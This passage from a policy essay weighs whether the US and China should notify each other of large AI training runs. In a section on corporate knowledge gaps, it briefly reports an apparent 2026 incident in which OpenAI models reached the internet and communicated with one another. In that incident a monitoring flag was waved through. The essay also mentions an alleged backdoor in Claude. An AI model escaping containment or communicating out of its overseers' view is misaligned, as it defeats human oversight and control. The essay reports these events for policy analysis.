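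They also reach the opposite conclusion to Coe and Vaynman about exposure. They want governments to agree not to bury or fortify their largest data centres, because a project that cannot be sabotaged would terrify everyone else. On that view, a notice that makes a site easier to attack is reassuring because of that exposure. Mueller replies that a state cannot maximise both protection and deliberate vulnerability, and that American computing power would be hard to make vulnerable on purpose because it belongs to several private companies.

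Resilience looks like the more practical answer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple rather than try to win the race or slow it. If a developer could move its work to another site and restart from a saved copy, sabotage would gain the attacker only a few weeks, and the government could announce the run with less worry. But a country that starts sending notices before it has built up this resilience will be sending them when they are most dangerous.

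Openness by one side alone is riskier still. Kreps compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both were open, but either loses if it is open alone. She suggests small steps that each side can check before it takes the next. China has long had a similar worry, that openness favours the stronger military, and American companies fear that their models would be copied.

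### What companies know and governments don't

The US government would have to rely on companies for the facts in its notices, and the companies do not always know what they have. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers have most of the knowledge about the newest systems but only governments can manage a crisis.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the gap can exist inside one company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. By OpenAI's own account, one team had seen models reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem on 5 July did not understand how the models were communicating with each other. As with Norway's letter in 1995, the information did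 not reach the people who needed it. Even a willing government office could have passed nothing useful to Beijing in those weeks.

Companies also have an interest in sounding impressive. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its military, and regrets that the US government has much less influence over the subject than companies that want to attract investors. If a government based its notice on a company's forecast, it might send a rival a claim meant to impress shareholders. A notice limited to site, date and size would be safer because it would leave out such forecasts.

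### Whether notice would speed up the race

Miles Brundage, whose essay is in the same collection, argues that competition already leads developers to cut corners. Outside testing of new models used to take months in some cases, but by 2025 it took days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does. A notice that a rival is about to train a much larger model would reach the government as well as the companies, and would add to this pressure.

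Two disclosures in 2026 had effects of this kind. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point towards renewed talks between the two countries. But Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and in June the US government restricted foreign use of Mythos and a related model. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley, a dispute over whether Chinese companies had copied American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's talk of sanctions.

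Both were public announcements, and a confidential notice between two offices would attract less attention. It would also give the recipient little time to react, since thirty days is too short to build a data centre or buy many chips. If the developer plans to release the model, everyone will hear about it within months anyway. A notice would affect the race most if the developer meant to keep the model internal, because the rival might otherwise never have known about it.

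Notices could also slow a race driven by exaggerated fears. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". That is a guess about Chinese behaviour, and the two sides have no agreed way to test it. If China had announced every large training run for several years, a few months without a notice would be some evidence that it had slowed down. But this would require a long, reliable record and a notification trigger that covered the runs that matter, and compute thresholds have been poor at covering them. So in the first years of an agreement, the pressure to race would probably outweigh any reassurance from notices.

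### How much trust notice requires

Analysts disagree about whether an AI alert system requires mutual trust, and their views do not divide neatly by country. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, who expects substantive progress only after the two sides have built trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told them that an alert mechanism does not require trust, because both countries need only admit that they share some weaknesses. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, agrees with Sun. It suspects that Beijing worries less about losing control of Chinese models than about an American company rushing out a dangerous one. That worry would give China a selfish reason to want information.

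MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, are more cautious. They want technical experts to exchange methods and warnings without bargaining, and would put off red lines and limits on release until some trust has returned. They would consider it premature to make a deal with China in which each side promises to announce its training runs. They do suggest that the two sides commit to contacting each other about urgent developments between meetings, which is closer to an incident alert.

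Chinese officials have spoken favourably about early warning in general. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compiled to encourage an agreement, quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang on the danger of "reckless competition" and Xi's call in July for early warning and emergency response systems. But these statements include no offer to announce a training run. Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the talks, and criticises Washington for treating China's AI progress as a threat while discussing shared risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expressed the American fear in September, writing that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

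According to the Center for American Progress, a post by China's state broadcaster in late August demanded that the two sides first separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. That condition bears directly on notices. A test of an unreleased model's hacking ability is fairly clearly a security matter, but a large training run could be either, and Chinese officials might well see an American request for notice of Chinese training runs as commercial spying.

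Whether notice would steady relations or upset them therefore depends on facts that vary from one case to the next.

| Depends on | Notice would steady relations if | Notice would provoke if |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's suspicion beforehand | It already fears most large runs | It was calm or unaware |
| The activity | It is routine, and the notice shows as much | It promises a lead the rival thinks it cannot close |
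| Sabotage | It is costly, easy to trace and soon repaired | It is cheap, deniable and decisive |
| Details in the notice | The rival's satellites already show most of them | They reveal when and where to strike |
| After an unexplained intrusion | Developers can search their records within days | The government issues confident denials that prove false |
| Companies and ministries at home | They learn that the rival is slower than they feared | They learn that they are behind and cut back on testing |

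The disputes Xiao lists from 2026 are about copied models, sanctions, import restrictions and an alleged backdoor in Claude. They are serious, but they do not suggest that either government expects the other to seize control of the world. If they reflect official thinking, suspicion of ordinary training runs is still fairly low, and the first row of the table counts against announcing a spectacular one. If either government came to believe that every large data centre was part of a bid for dominance, the same row would count in favour of an announcement, but that government would also be much less likely to believe it.
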